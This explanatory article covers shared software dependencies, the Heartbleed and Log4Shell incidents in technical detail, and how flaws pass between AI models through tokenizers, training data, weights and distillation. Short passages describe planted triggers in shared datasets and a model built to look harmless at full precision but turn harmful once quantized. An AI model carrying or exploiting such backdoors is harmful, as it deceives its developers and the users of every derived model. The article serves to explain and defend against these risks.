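# Shared software dependencies from Heartbleed and Log4Shell to the xz backdoor, and inherited flaws in AI models

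## How products come to share software and models

Most software contains code that its makers did not write. Much of it comes from open-source components, which anyone may use, change and pass on, and the same few components turn up in thousands of otherwise unrelated products. A flaw in one component could therefore make all those products fail together. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models often work in a similar way, starting from a model that somebody else has trained, and a flaw in that model could reappear in everything built on it. Most of the evidence about software comes from three incidents: the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, and the backdoor discovered in the xz compression tools in 2024. The evidence about models comes mainly from experiments and surveys of public model collections.

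### How a program takes in other people's code

A library is code that other programs call to do a job, such as drawing a chart or encrypting a message. If a program needs a library to work, the library is one of its dependencies. *Our Software Dependency Problem* (Cox, 2019) describes adding a dependency as outsourcing the work of designing, writing, testing, debugging and maintaining that part of the program to someone else on the internet, often a stranger.

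Suppose a shop sells bicycle parts through its website. The website's developer installed a ready-made payment module rather than writing her own code for card payments, and that module calls a small library to decode messages from the bank. The payment module is a direct dependency of the website because the developer chose it. The decoding library is a transitive dependency, meaning a dependency of a dependency. Nobody at the shop chose it, the owner has never heard of it, and the developer may not have either. If the library mishandles a message in a dangerous way, the website has that problem too.

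The payment module came from a package registry, a public collection of downloadable components called packages. Most programming languages have one, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. A program called a package manager fetches the package a developer asks for and every other package it depends on, directly or indirectly. Each package has one or more maintainers, who can change it and release new versions. Some maintainers belong to paid teams, but many look after a personal project in their spare time.

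Dependency chains grow quickly. In the essay *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?*, a programmer counts 161 indirect dependencies behind 20 direct ones and notes that he has to trust all of them equally, however far down the chain they are. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Cox counts 1,581 packages behind kubelet, a utility from the Kubernetes system for running software across many machines, and still considers it fairly small.

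Some shared code never appears as a separate item. A developer can paste the code into her own product, or bundle a finished copy of a library inside a package, which programmers call vendoring. A vendored copy works on any machine, whatever else is installed. But the operating system's update service does not cover the copy, so whoever bundled it has to replace it when a fix comes out. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100,000 most popular Python packages and found that only 1,878, about 2 percent, vendored outside libraries in this way. Through transitive dependencies, those packages affected 28 percent of PyPI.

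Updates travel along the same paths. The shop's developer can let the package manager install the newest compatible release of each dependency whenever she rebuilds the site, or she can pin an exact version until she chooses to change it. Automatic updating brings in fixes quickly, but it would bring in a sabotaged release just as quickly. Pinning prevents unexpected changes but keeps old flaws in place. Alexopoulos and colleagues found 16,511 packages that depended on Pillow, a Python image library, and 3,424 of them pinned a version with a known flaw.

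### Why reuse makes sense and its risk is hard to see

The shop has very good reasons to use the payment module. Writing one from scratch would take weeks, and the result would probably be worse. Many other people have already run into bugs in a widely used package and reported them, and if its maintainer quits, there is a fair chance that one of its users will take over. The shop's code and the bank's code also have to agree on every detail of the message format, and the easy way to get that right is to use the library that everybody else uses.

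A company can avoid a dependency by writing the code itself, but that takes resources that Google has and a seller of bicycle parts does not. Cox writes that he and a colleague at Google planned to build a code search engine on PCRE, a popular library for matching patterns in text. After learning that PCRE had a history of memory errors, they planned to isolate part of it, then to replace part of it, and finally rewrote the whole library.

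Cox also describes the risk of a bad dependency as an expected cost, found by multiplying the cost of each possible bad outcome by its probability and adding the results. A developer can usually make a rough estimate of the costs, since she knows what her website does and what data it holds. The probabilities are harder to estimate because they depend on code she has not read and people she has not met. Companies that bought software from a known seller could rely on a contract, and older open-source projects had reputations built over years, but Cox complains that the many small packages that came later offered neither assurance. The calculation also covers only one product at a time, a limitation he does not dwell on. A developer who does it correctly for her own shop has no reason to count the thousands of other sites that would break in the same week, so many sensible decisions can add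 up to a large shared exposure that no developer's estimate includes.

Developers can be unaware of which packages their software depends on. In January 2019, almost a thousand npm packages listed escape-string-regexp, a package with a single eight-line function, as a direct dependency. Counting indirect dependencies, Cox puts the number at about 225,000, or 30 percent of the registry's 750,000 packages. The makers of several popular JavaScript projects discovered that they depended on left-pad, a package of about the same size, only when its author deleted it in March 2016 and most users' builds stopped working. Even a company that knows which component is flawed can fail to find every copy of it. On March 8, 2017, the day after a repaired version of Apache Struts came out, the credit bureau Equifax received a government notice to update the software. It scanned its systems twice in the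 following week, but both scans missed a group of public web servers, which attackers found in May.

Buyers of commercial software also rely on shared code. Cox points out that almost all closed-source programs use open-source components, so a customer who cannot inspect the code may still be running the same library as users of other products.

### Accidents, planted flaws and repairs

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can exploit. A backdoor is a hidden function that someone planted on purpose, to give its author access or to make the system misbehave when triggered. Both spread through dependencies in the same way, and a user who has installed one may find it hard to tell which it is. Cox treats them as separate problems with separate remedies. As an example of a vulnerability, Cox gives an iPhone flaw, repaired by Apple in 2021, that let attackers take over a phone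 by sending it a message with a crafted image. The flaw was unintentional and lay in an open-source image decoder that did not check its input properly. As an example of a backdoor, Cox gives the npm package event-stream, in which researchers in 2018 found disguised code that stole bitcoin from users of one wallet app.

The flaws behind Heartbleed and Log4Shell were unintentional, while the xz backdoor was deliberate. Tests and audits have a reasonable chance of finding an honest mistake because nobody has tried to hide it. Someone who plants a backdoor knows about the tests and can work around them, so defenders also have to check who is allowed to release new versions and whether the published package matches the public source code.

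Either can be fixed with a patch, a change that removes a flaw from software already in use. A patch reaches products through the same chain of dependencies as the flaw did. After the maintainer of the decoding library fixes the flaw, the payment module must accept the new version, and then the shop's developer must rebuild the website and put it online. Anyone in the chain who has pinned an old version or bundled an old copy keeps the flaw.

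### How AI models derive from one another

Suppose the shop adds an assistant that answers customers' questions about brake pads. The firm that sells the assistant almost certainly did not train a language model from scratch. A language model is a neural network, and how it responds to an input depends on its weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the long first stage, developers run the network over a huge dataset of text and adjust the weights to make it better at predicting missing or upcoming words. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data like this, which others can adapt to many tasks.

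A base model is a trained model that someone uses as the starting point for another. Developers usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a few thousand exchanges between customers and a bicycle shop. Fine-tuning starts with the base model's weights and changes them slightly. The economic reason for reusing a base model is the same as for reusing the payment module. Pretraining is expensive, and the finished base model is available for download or for a modest fee.

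Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers and model outputs. A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into the numbered units, called tokens, that a language model processes. The complete list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Because a model has weights tied to every entry in its vocabulary, anyone who fine-tunes it will nearly always keep its tokenizer. Developers who train a new model may also borrow an existing tokenizer to save work. Model outputs are reused in distillation, where a developer trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model, typically to get a smaller model that behaves much like a larger one. The student can have a different design and need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

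Borrowing among models and datasets is harder to trace than borrowing among software libraries. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) started from 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and tried to list every library, model and dataset they depended on. Libraries were easy to identify because applications come with a file that names them. For models and datasets, the researchers had to rely on what uploaders had chosen to write. They could still trace about nine in ten of the models back to 161 root models. Among 2,406 datasets, they found only 68 links showing that one was derived from another, and they attributed the low number to poor documentation.

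### Four routes for an inherited flaw

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability of a language model system as a weakness in its design, construction or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. This covers faulty code as well as flaws that a model has learned, which can't be traced to a single line of code. A learned flaw can pass from one model to many through the vocabulary, training data, weights or outputs.

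A tokenizer's vocabulary is flawed if it includes a token that almost never appears in a model's training text. The model gets little or no practice with that token and may misread any input that contains it. Developers who reuse the tokenizer inherit the token even if they train all the weights from scratch, though whether it causes harm depends on their training text. Natanzi and Tang also list tampering with tokenizer files among the risks of packaging and distributing a model.

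Unrelated models can share flaws through their training data. Two companies that have never exchanged a file can both download the same public dataset, and both models may then learn the same error, bias or planted trigger. Often, a flaw in the data also enters the weights of a base model that other developers then adapt. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (2024) defines its subject as the harm that appears when a developer adapts a model pretrained on biased data, and treats that harm as a function of the data and methods used in both pretraining and adaptation. On this definition, the same base model could do harm in one adapted version and very little in another.

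Flaws pass most directly through weights, because the new model begins as a copy of the old one. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may overwrite a flaw, but it isn't guaranteed to. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that quantized models, which store each weight with fewer digits so that they run on cheaper hardware, inherit the vulnerabilities of the originals and add weaknesses of their own. NIST also cites work in which an attacker prepares a model that looks harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when quantized, so testing the original is not enough to show that the quantized copy is safe.

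Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answers, so the student will also reproduce some of the wrong ones. It requires only the ability to query the teacher and save its replies, not access to the teacher's files. Comparing the two models' weights would not reveal the connection.

### Sharing a component and sharing its flaw

Two products can contain the same component without having the same flaw. In software, one copy may already include the fix, or the program may never call the broken function. If the mistake in the decoding library affects only messages about refunds in foreign currencies, and the bicycle shop never asks for those, the mistake doesn't affect the shop.

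Alexopoulos and colleagues found 70 Python packages that bundled the current line of PCRE, the pattern-matching library. Judged by version number, 61 of them had a certain known vulnerability. But many of the copies came from Linux distributions, which add security fixes to old versions without changing the main version number. Once the researchers had traced where each copy came from, 2 vulnerable packages remained. Across a wider set of flaws, they counted 3,831 packages that pinned a vulnerable version of some dependency. In 312 of those, the package's own code could reach the vulnerable function. They note that reaching the function does not prove an attack would work, and that their analysis can miss some paths. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023) also distinguishes Java packages that merely have a vulnerable dependency somewhere in the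 chain from those that call the vulnerable code. Counting the first group shows how many products need checking, but the count is easy to mistake for the number in danger.

Part of this also applies to models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, in many cases because the file format allows hidden code to run when someone opens the file. They found 3,757 of the models mentioned in at least one open-source project. They note that such a file poses little practical risk if nobody loads it. Developers had fine-tuned one popular text classifier on the list into 24 other models, only some of which kept the unsafe format. In such cases the danger comes from the file format, so a developer can remove it without changing any of the model's weights.

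Flaws in what a model has learned allow no such neat check, since there is no separate function that a product either calls or leaves alone. One has to compare how the models behave. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure for this. Take several systems that judge the same people, and find the share of people whom every system gets wrong. Then divide by the share one would expect if the errors were unrelated, which is the product of the separate error rates:

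H = (share of people whom all systems fail) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

If two hiring tools each wrongly reject one applicant in ten and their errors are unrelated, both would wrongly reject the same applicant one time in a hundred. If both actually do so five times in a hundred, H is 5, the observed rate divided by the expected rate. An H of 1 means the systems fail together only as often as they would by chance.

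The researchers used this measure to test what they call the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from common parts will fail the same people more often. Sharing training data reliably raised the measure on three datasets used to study fairness. Sharing a base model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers, and much depended on how they adapted it. For both images and text, failures were more alike when they left the base model's weights unchanged and trained only a small final layer on top than when they fine-tuned the model. The models were small by present standards, and the failures were ordinary classification errors that no attacker was looking for. Still, Bommasani and colleagues' 2021 claim that all adapted models inherit any flaw in their base model was too strong for errors of this kind.

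## Heartbleed and the missing length check in OpenSSL

OpenSSL, an open-source library dating from 1998, encrypts connections between computers so that nobody along the way can read or alter the traffic. It uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects every web address beginning with "https". By 2014, the popular web servers Apache and Nginx, which send pages to visitors, used OpenSSL, as did many mail servers, databases and private-network products. On April 7, 2014, the project announced a flaw that became known as Heartbleed. For two years, one small feature of the library had let strangers read the memory of computers that ran it.

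### How the bug worked

When an encrypted connection goes quiet, either computer may need to check that the other is still there. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) specifies a "heartbeat" message for this check. The message carries some content, called the payload, which the receiver must send back. It consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes stating the payload's length, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding, which the receiver ignores.

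The receiver therefore has the length that the sender claims and can also work out the length from the size of the message that arrived. The faulty versions of OpenSSL used the claimed length without comparing the two.

Suppose an attacker sends the five-byte payload HELLO but claims that it is 40,000 bytes long. The whole message is 24 bytes: 1 for the type, 2 for the length field, 5 for the payload and 16 for padding. The server reads the claimed length, makes room for a reply of that size and copies 40,000 bytes into it. The first five bytes are HELLO and the next 16 are the attacker's padding. The other 39,979 are whatever came next in the server's memory, and the server sends all 40,000 back to the attacker.

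Those bytes could include another visitor's password or the server's private key, the secret number that proves its identity. The two-byte length field could hold a value of at most 65,535, so each request could extract up to about 64 kilobytes. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) explains that an attacker could choose how much memory to read but not which part. An attacker would therefore repeat the request many times. OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeat messages, so the victim's logs would not show the attack. OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014) warns that a malicious server could also read the memory of a client that connected to it.

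The specification already told receivers to discard any message whose stated length was too large, so the mistake was in OpenSSL's code and not in the design. BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, the copy of the repair in Google's own version of the library, removes the lines that read the claimed length without checking it. The new test appears in a copy of the code hosted by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. In words, it comes to this:

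discard the message if 1 + 2 + claimed payload length + 16 > actual message length

For the attacker's message, the left side is 40,019 and the right side is 24, so the server drops it. A HELLO message that states its true length gives 24 on both sides, so the server replies.

### Two years in public code

Robin Seggelmann, the first author of the specification, also wrote the OpenSSL code, so he knew the rule it broke. Another member of the team reviewed his work and missed the mistake too. The project added the feature on December 31, 2011, and released it in version 1.0.1 on March 14, 2012. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues question why popular websites had the feature switched on, since it was intended for a variant of TLS that they did not need. Administrators could not turn it off in a settings file and had to rebuild the library without it.

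The project had very few people to look for such mistakes. Steve Marquess, president of the foundation that handled its finances, told LinuxInsider that the developers were "mostly part-time volunteers with full-time day jobs". They had received less than $2,000 in donations the year before, which he called typical. According to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, the project had one full-time employee, and Marquess thought it needed half a dozen. ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 a year would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

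That calculation leaves out most of the project's income. The foundation also sold support and consulting, though its annual income never reached $1 million, and customers mainly paid for new features, not for checking old code. After the announcement, donors sent about $9,000, mostly small sums from individuals. An industry fund later paid for two full-time developers for three years, according to OpenSSL (2023).

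Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught the bug, and a project with more money could have paid for more reviews. But lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because large companies with their own security teams used OpenSSL throughout those two years and could read its source code.

### Two discoveries and a hurried disclosure

Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the flaw on March 21, 2014. Google repaired its own servers the same day but did not tell the OpenSSL team until April 1. By then CloudFlare, a company that handles traffic for many other websites, had received a private warning. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon independently found the same flaw on April 2. It informed Finland's national cybersecurity centre the next day and bought the domain heartbleed.com on April 5.

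The Finnish centre contacted OpenSSL on April 7. The team now knew that two groups had found the bug within two weeks of each other, and it decided to publish at once. Version 1.0.1g came out at 17:49 UTC and the security advisory at 20:37. A contributor to a mailing list run by Openwall (2014) suspected that the team had intended to wait two more days, but reasoned that criminals had probably found the flaw as well.

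Some Linux distributions, including Red Hat and Debian, had less than a day's warning, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. The Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reports that security experts accused Google of protecting itself and leaving rivals such as Yahoo exposed. Yahoo was still vulnerable 22 hours after the announcement. Durumeric and colleagues also blame hasty and poorly coordinated disclosure for slow repairs, but they acknowledge that warning more companies in advance makes a leak more likely.

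### How many servers were exposed

Durumeric and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites, as ranked by the company Alexa, and random samples of 1 percent of all public internet addresses. Their test message was a heartbeat with no payload, no padding and a stated length of zero. Vulnerable servers replied with a few bytes of random padding instead of rejecting the message as they should have. This revealed the flaw without exposing any private memory. Because of a bug, the scanner recorded a server as safe when a test timed out. The researchers estimate that it missed between 6.5 and 10.5 percent of cases, so any single scan somewhat undercounts vulnerable servers.

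The scans began two days after the disclosure, when many sites had already fixed the flaw, so the researchers had to estimate the initial share of vulnerable sites from indirect evidence. They found that 60 percent of HTTPS sites in the top million supported heartbeats and that 91 percent of those ran web server software known to be affected. This gives an upper limit of about 55 percent, which assumes that all of those sites started with a faulty version.

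The lower limit comes from a survey made before the disclosure, in which 32.6 percent of sites supported TLS 1.1 or 1.2. OpenSSL added these newer versions of the protocol in the same release as heartbeats. Of the sites that supported them, 72.7 percent ran affected server software, which gives a lower limit of about 24 percent of all sites surveyed.

The range of 24 to 55 percent applies only to HTTPS sites in the top million. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 17 percent for all HTTPS web servers. Codenomicon's widely repeated figure of 66 percent was the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, so it included sites that ran older versions of OpenSSL or had disabled the heartbeat feature. Among the 100 most popular sites, at least 44 had been vulnerable.

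The researchers also identified 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, including office printers, firewalls, security cameras, video conferencing systems and a cash register system for pizza restaurants. Someone who bought one of these printers had probably never heard of OpenSSL.

Products that used a different TLS library were not vulnerable to Heartbleed. Durumeric and colleagues name six such libraries, including GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, that rejected their test message or did not support heartbeats. Microsoft had its own library, so its IIS web server, Exchange mail server and SQL Server database were safe. Durumeric and colleagues also list the Jetty web server, the Openfire chat server and the Oracle, CouchDB, Cassandra and Redis databases as unaffected. The code in other libraries was not necessarily better, though. Dettman (2014), in *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds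 checking (not exploitable)*, replies to a report that GnuTLS also checked heartbeat lengths wrongly, in a way that attackers could not exploit.

A site with a safe web server could still be vulnerable if a machine in front of that server used OpenSSL. The security writer Troy Hunt gives the example of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It ran on Microsoft's web server, but visitors' encrypted connections ended at separate machines that used OpenSSL, and a scan the day after the disclosure found the site vulnerable.

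Some products that contained OpenSSL were not vulnerable to Heartbleed. Versions before 1.0.1 had no heartbeat feature, so a developer who had not updated for more than two years avoided this flaw. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, used OpenSSL's cryptographic functions but not its TLS code, and Luxembourg's computer emergency team, CIRCL (2014), listed it as unaffected.

### How quickly the owners made repairs

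Within 22 hours of the disclosure, all but five of the top 100 sites were safe, and within 48 hours all of the top 500 were. Across the top million, 11 percent of HTTPS sites were still vulnerable after two days. That share fell quickly for about two weeks and then hardly moved. On June 4, almost two months after the disclosure, it was still 3 percent.

Two days after disclosure, ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained 57 percent of the vulnerable HTTPS servers on the internet but under 9 percent of all HTTPS servers. When several of those companies installed the patch on April 22 and 23, the vulnerable share of all HTTPS servers dropped from 4.6 to 2.6 percent in a single day. Embedded devices made up 56 percent of the vulnerable machines found on April 24, and the researchers thought many owners had no way to update them yet.

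Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether direct warnings would increase patching. They excluded embedded devices and looked up contact addresses for the networks that contained about 150,000 of the remaining vulnerable machines. They randomly split the contacts into two groups, emailing the first on April 28 and the second on May 7. Just before the second group was emailed, 39.5 percent of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8 percent of the second, a difference of about 13 percentage points, or 47 percent in relative terms. A contact counted as having started once one machine on its list was safe, so the figures don't measure how many finished patching. Both groups later levelled off at around 57 percent.

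Seventeen of the contacts answered a short survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed and had taken some action, so the emails did not seem to work by telling people about the flaw. They most often said that they did not control the remaining machines or that their scans had missed them. The sample is small, but Equifax's scans also missed vulnerable servers three years later.

The last vulnerable servers mattered less than their number suggests. CERT.at's *Heartbleed* (2017) found that about 0.22 percent of the TLS servers behind Austrian domains still had the flaw in January 2017. Most of the affected web domains were on two servers, one hosting unused domains and the other hosting domains for sale.

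### Keys that a patch could not protect

Installing the patch stopped further leaks but did not protect a site whose private key an attacker had already copied. Each HTTPS site has a certificate, a signed document that links the site's name to its key. Anyone with the private key can use the certificate to impersonate the site. In some configurations, they can also decrypt traffic recorded earlier. The owner of a vulnerable site therefore had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate for it and ask the issuer to revoke (invalidate) the old certificate.

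Few of the slower owners did this. Among the sites that were still vulnerable two days after disclosure, 73 percent installed the patch within a month, but only 10 percent replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14 percent reused the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection, and only 19 percent had the old certificate revoked.

Zhang and colleagues obtained a somewhat better result because they could recognize servers that had once run a vulnerable version, even if the owner had since fixed them, and so included sites that had reacted in the first two days. Three weeks after disclosure, owners had not replaced 73 percent of the certificates at risk and had not revoked 87 percent. Neither study shows how many of the certificates' private keys attackers had stolen, so the figures measure only how many sites remained exposed.

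Revocation was also expensive. Browsers have to download lists of revoked certificates, and CloudFlare estimated that distributing the longer list after it revoked its customers' certificates would cost about $400,000 a month.

### What the saved traffic can show

Because OpenSSL had logged nothing, Durumeric and colleagues searched for early attacks in recorded network traffic. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had saved its traffic from February and March in 2012 and 2013, and from January 23 to April 30, 2014. The researchers also had recordings from a supercomputing centre from February 2014 on, from a research institute for April 2014, and from a decoy server on Amazon's cloud from November 2013 on. None of the recordings contained an attempt to exploit Heartbleed before the disclosure.

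The first attempt to exploit Heartbleed came 21 and a half hours after the announcement, and by the end of April researchers had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources. Many were harmless, since one public testing service made 3,964 of them. There were also some real thefts. At BTCJam, a bitcoin service, attackers used stolen login details to take 28 bitcoin, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers, who got their money back.

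The recordings are good evidence that nobody was scanning the whole internet for the flaw during the periods they cover. But they don't cover most of 2012 and 2013, and even in the periods they do cover, they would miss an attacker who targeted a few valuable servers elsewhere. They therefore cannot show whether the US National Security Agency knew about the bug before it became public, as Bloomberg claimed. Virus Bulletin's *A week of Heartbleed* (2014) describes that claim as resting on two anonymous sources, and the agency denied it.

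## Log4Shell and the logging feature that ran attackers' code

On December 9, 2021, news spread of a flaw in Log4j, an open-source library that Java programs use to record their own activity. The flaw, which came to be known as Log4Shell, let attackers run their own code on a server, whereas Heartbleed had let them read a server's memory. Sometimes they could do this just by typing the right text into a login form. The US National Vulnerability Database gave Log4Shell the highest possible severity score, 10.0, because an attacker needed little effort, no account on the target machine and no help from its user.

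### What a logging library does

If the bicycle shop's website breaks down at night, its developer will want to know what it was doing when it failed. She can find out from the log, a file in which the program records each page request, failed login and error as it happens. Any programmer can write the few lines of code that save a message to a file, but the developer will soon want to separate errors from routine messages, start a new file every day and get an alert when payments fail. A logging library already does all of this.

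Log4j dates from 1999. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, says in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that Log4j is popular because it is free, simple and good at its job. Developers have built it into thousands of other packages. It was downloaded 28.6 million times between August and November 2021, which made it only the 252nd most popular component. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit.

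### How a line of text became an instruction

Developers can also use lookups, which are short expressions in a special syntax that Log4j replaces with the values they stand for. *Log4j2の脆弱性(CVE-2021-44228)について* (Graham-Cumming, 2021) gives the harmless example of a lookup that inserts the version of Java running the program.

In July 2013, a member of the open-source community proposed a new kind of lookup and sent the code. The lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a part of Java since the late 1990s that lets a program fetch data by name from a directory. The directory can be on any computer on the internet, and it can return a Java object, a bundle of data that can bring code with it. The Log4j team reviewed and accepted the proposal.

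Log4j performed lookups in its settings, which the developer writes, and in log messages, which often contain text from strangers.

An attacker put text in a field that the website was likely to log, such as the username or the line in which a browser identifies itself. The text included a lookup with the address of a computer the attacker controlled. The website passed the text to Log4j, which recognized the lookup and contacted the address. The attacker's computer replied with an object containing code, and the server ran it.

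The attack could work even if the website did not use Java. Graham-Cumming imagines a customer who places an order under a malicious first name. The name passes from the web server to a customer database and then to a billing system, which uses Java and logs any name it cannot find. The attacker's code then runs on a machine the attacker could not contact directly.

Heartbleed was a coding mistake, whereas the Log4j lookup did what its author had proposed and the team had approved. They had not foreseen the consequence of treating a stranger's lookup the same as the developer's.

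Tests that compare a program with its intended behaviour do little to catch such a mistake. Apache's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive audit might have. The Board thought that a review by someone who understood the security risks of JNDI could have found it in 2013, but the volunteers had no money or staff for one. Two researchers showed at the 2016 Black Hat security conference how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, but Log4j kept its lookup for another five years.

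### Four upgrades in eighteen days

On November 24, 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. Apache decided it couldn't keep the flaw secret while so many users prepared, and its developers discussed the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do. They posted a trial version of the fix on December 6. Three days later the engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, where a security company had posted a partly blacked-out picture of an attack. The Board suspects the company worked out the flaw from the trial version but could not confirm this.

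Apache released version 2.15.0 on December 10, earlier than it had planned. By then many researchers were examining Log4j, and they soon found another way to run code, a way to make programs stop responding, and a flaw that attackers could exploit if they could already change the logging settings. Apache fixed these in versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1, the last on December 28. An administrator who installed each release promptly would have upgraded Log4j four times in 18 days.

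The earliest known use of the flaw was on December 1 and 2, and looked like somebody testing the engineer's demonstration. The Board had access to classified information as well as company data, and found no other use before December 9. On December 14, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw.

The Board praised the engineer for reporting the flaw to Apache first. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their own products to a ministry within two days, and several news organizations wrote that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba for reporting the Log4j flaw late. The Board could not verify the reason, but it feared that such punishments would discourage other researchers from warning maintainers.

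### Several layers down

Most companies had to find out whether they used Log4j before they could respond to the flaw. Neither Apache nor anyone else had a list of users. Java developers usually ship a program as an archive, a single compressed file that includes the libraries the program needs. One archive can contain another, so searching a disk for a file with Log4j's name may find nothing. Some developers also unpack a library and merge its parts with their own code. The Board lists this embedding as one reason common scanning methods missed the flaw. Some of the groups it interviewed used component lists, but none had found Log4j with them.

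On December 16, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages in the Java registry Maven Central with at least one version that depended on log4j-core or log4j-api, two parts of Log4j. That was more than 8 percent of the registry. After the official description of the flaw was corrected to name only log4j-core, Google reduced the figure to just over 17,000 packages, or about 4 percent, because roughly half the packages on the first list depended only on log4j-api, which was harmless. Even 4 percent is a lot, since the median flaw in Maven Central affects less than 0.1 percent of packages.

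Only about 7,000 of the packages in the first count depended on Log4j directly, so about 80 percent depended on it through other packages. Most had the vulnerable code five levels down, and a few had it nine levels down. These shares could differ somewhat for the 17,000 packages that depended on log4j-core. Google's numbers also exclude programs that companies distribute without using the registry.

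### How a fix climbs four layers

Suppose the bicycle shop buys a stock-keeping program from a small software firm. The program uses a reporting package, the reporting package uses a search library, and the search library logs with Log4j. The shop's owner sees one product, but a fix to Log4j has to pass through all four layers of software to reach the shop.

Java packages usually name an exact version of each dependency. When Log4j 2.15.0 comes out on December 10, the search library still requests the old version, so its maintainers have to change the request, run their tests and publish a release. Say this takes them 5 days. The reporting package can now switch to the new search library, but its only maintainer is busy and needs another 10 days. The software firm then spends 14 days testing and releasing its program. The shop can install the fix after

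5 + 10 + 14 = 29 days

which is January 8. Unfortunately, the search library's release of December 15 contains Log4j 2.15.0, and the second way of running code had become public the day before. Its maintainers have to publish again, and so does everybody above them. If the maintainer of the reporting package has abandoned it, the fix stops there.

JavaScript developers have less of this trouble because npm packages commonly accept a range of versions of their dependencies. The next build of the stock-keeping program would pick up the repaired library without any action by the maintainers of the packages in between.

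The software firm can take a shortcut by naming a fixed Log4j as a direct dependency of its own program, which overrides the old version, provided that the search library still works with the new one. This works because, as Google explains, a Java build uses an exact version only if no other version of the same package appears earlier in the chain. Some companies deleted the JNDI lookup from their copies of Log4j, or blocked outgoing connections so that a server could not fetch anything from an attacker. But the firm can override or alter Log4j only if it knows that its program includes it, and Log4j is three levels below the firm's own code.

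Maintainers moved quickly by the standards of Maven Central. In less than a week, they released fixed versions of 4,620 packages on Google's first list, about 13 percent. For earlier critical flaws, maintainers had fixed 48 percent of the affected packages since disclosure. Still, Google expected the full repair to take years.

### What the review board found

Log4Shell was the first case for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security had set up in February 2022. Over 90 days, the Board asked nearly 80 organizations and individuals for interviews or written answers. Participation was voluntary, and nine declined or never replied, including VMware, whose Horizon servers attackers had targeted in January, and Sonatype, which runs Maven Central. The Board also acknowledged that makers of medical devices and home networking equipment might have had different experiences.

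The organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, but few organizations did. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, which is more than 16 years of full-time work for one person. Efforts like this delayed other work, including fixing other vulnerabilities. Legal pressure may have helped. In January 2022, the Federal Trade Commission threatened to pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from the flaw, and the Board heard anecdotally that many companies acted because of this threat.

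When the Board finished its work in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it had expected to find serious damage. Attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. Criminals had still used it to install ransomware and cryptocurrency miners, and some state-backed groups had used it too.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin, as the Board admits. Nobody keeps a central record of break-ins, many victims do not look for the cause, and those who find it usually do not have to report it. Harmless scans by researchers were also hard to tell apart from attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Fifths of Log4j Apps Use Vulnerable Versions* (2023) cites research in which attackers first got in through Log4Shell in 31 percent of compromises. That figure is a share of known break-ins and does not show how many there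 were, so a low total could still reflect fast repairs, uninterested attackers or poor records.

### The copies that remain

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". Download figures since then are consistent with that forecast. They come from Sonatype, which has the best data because it can count every download from Maven Central, but also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for managing components.

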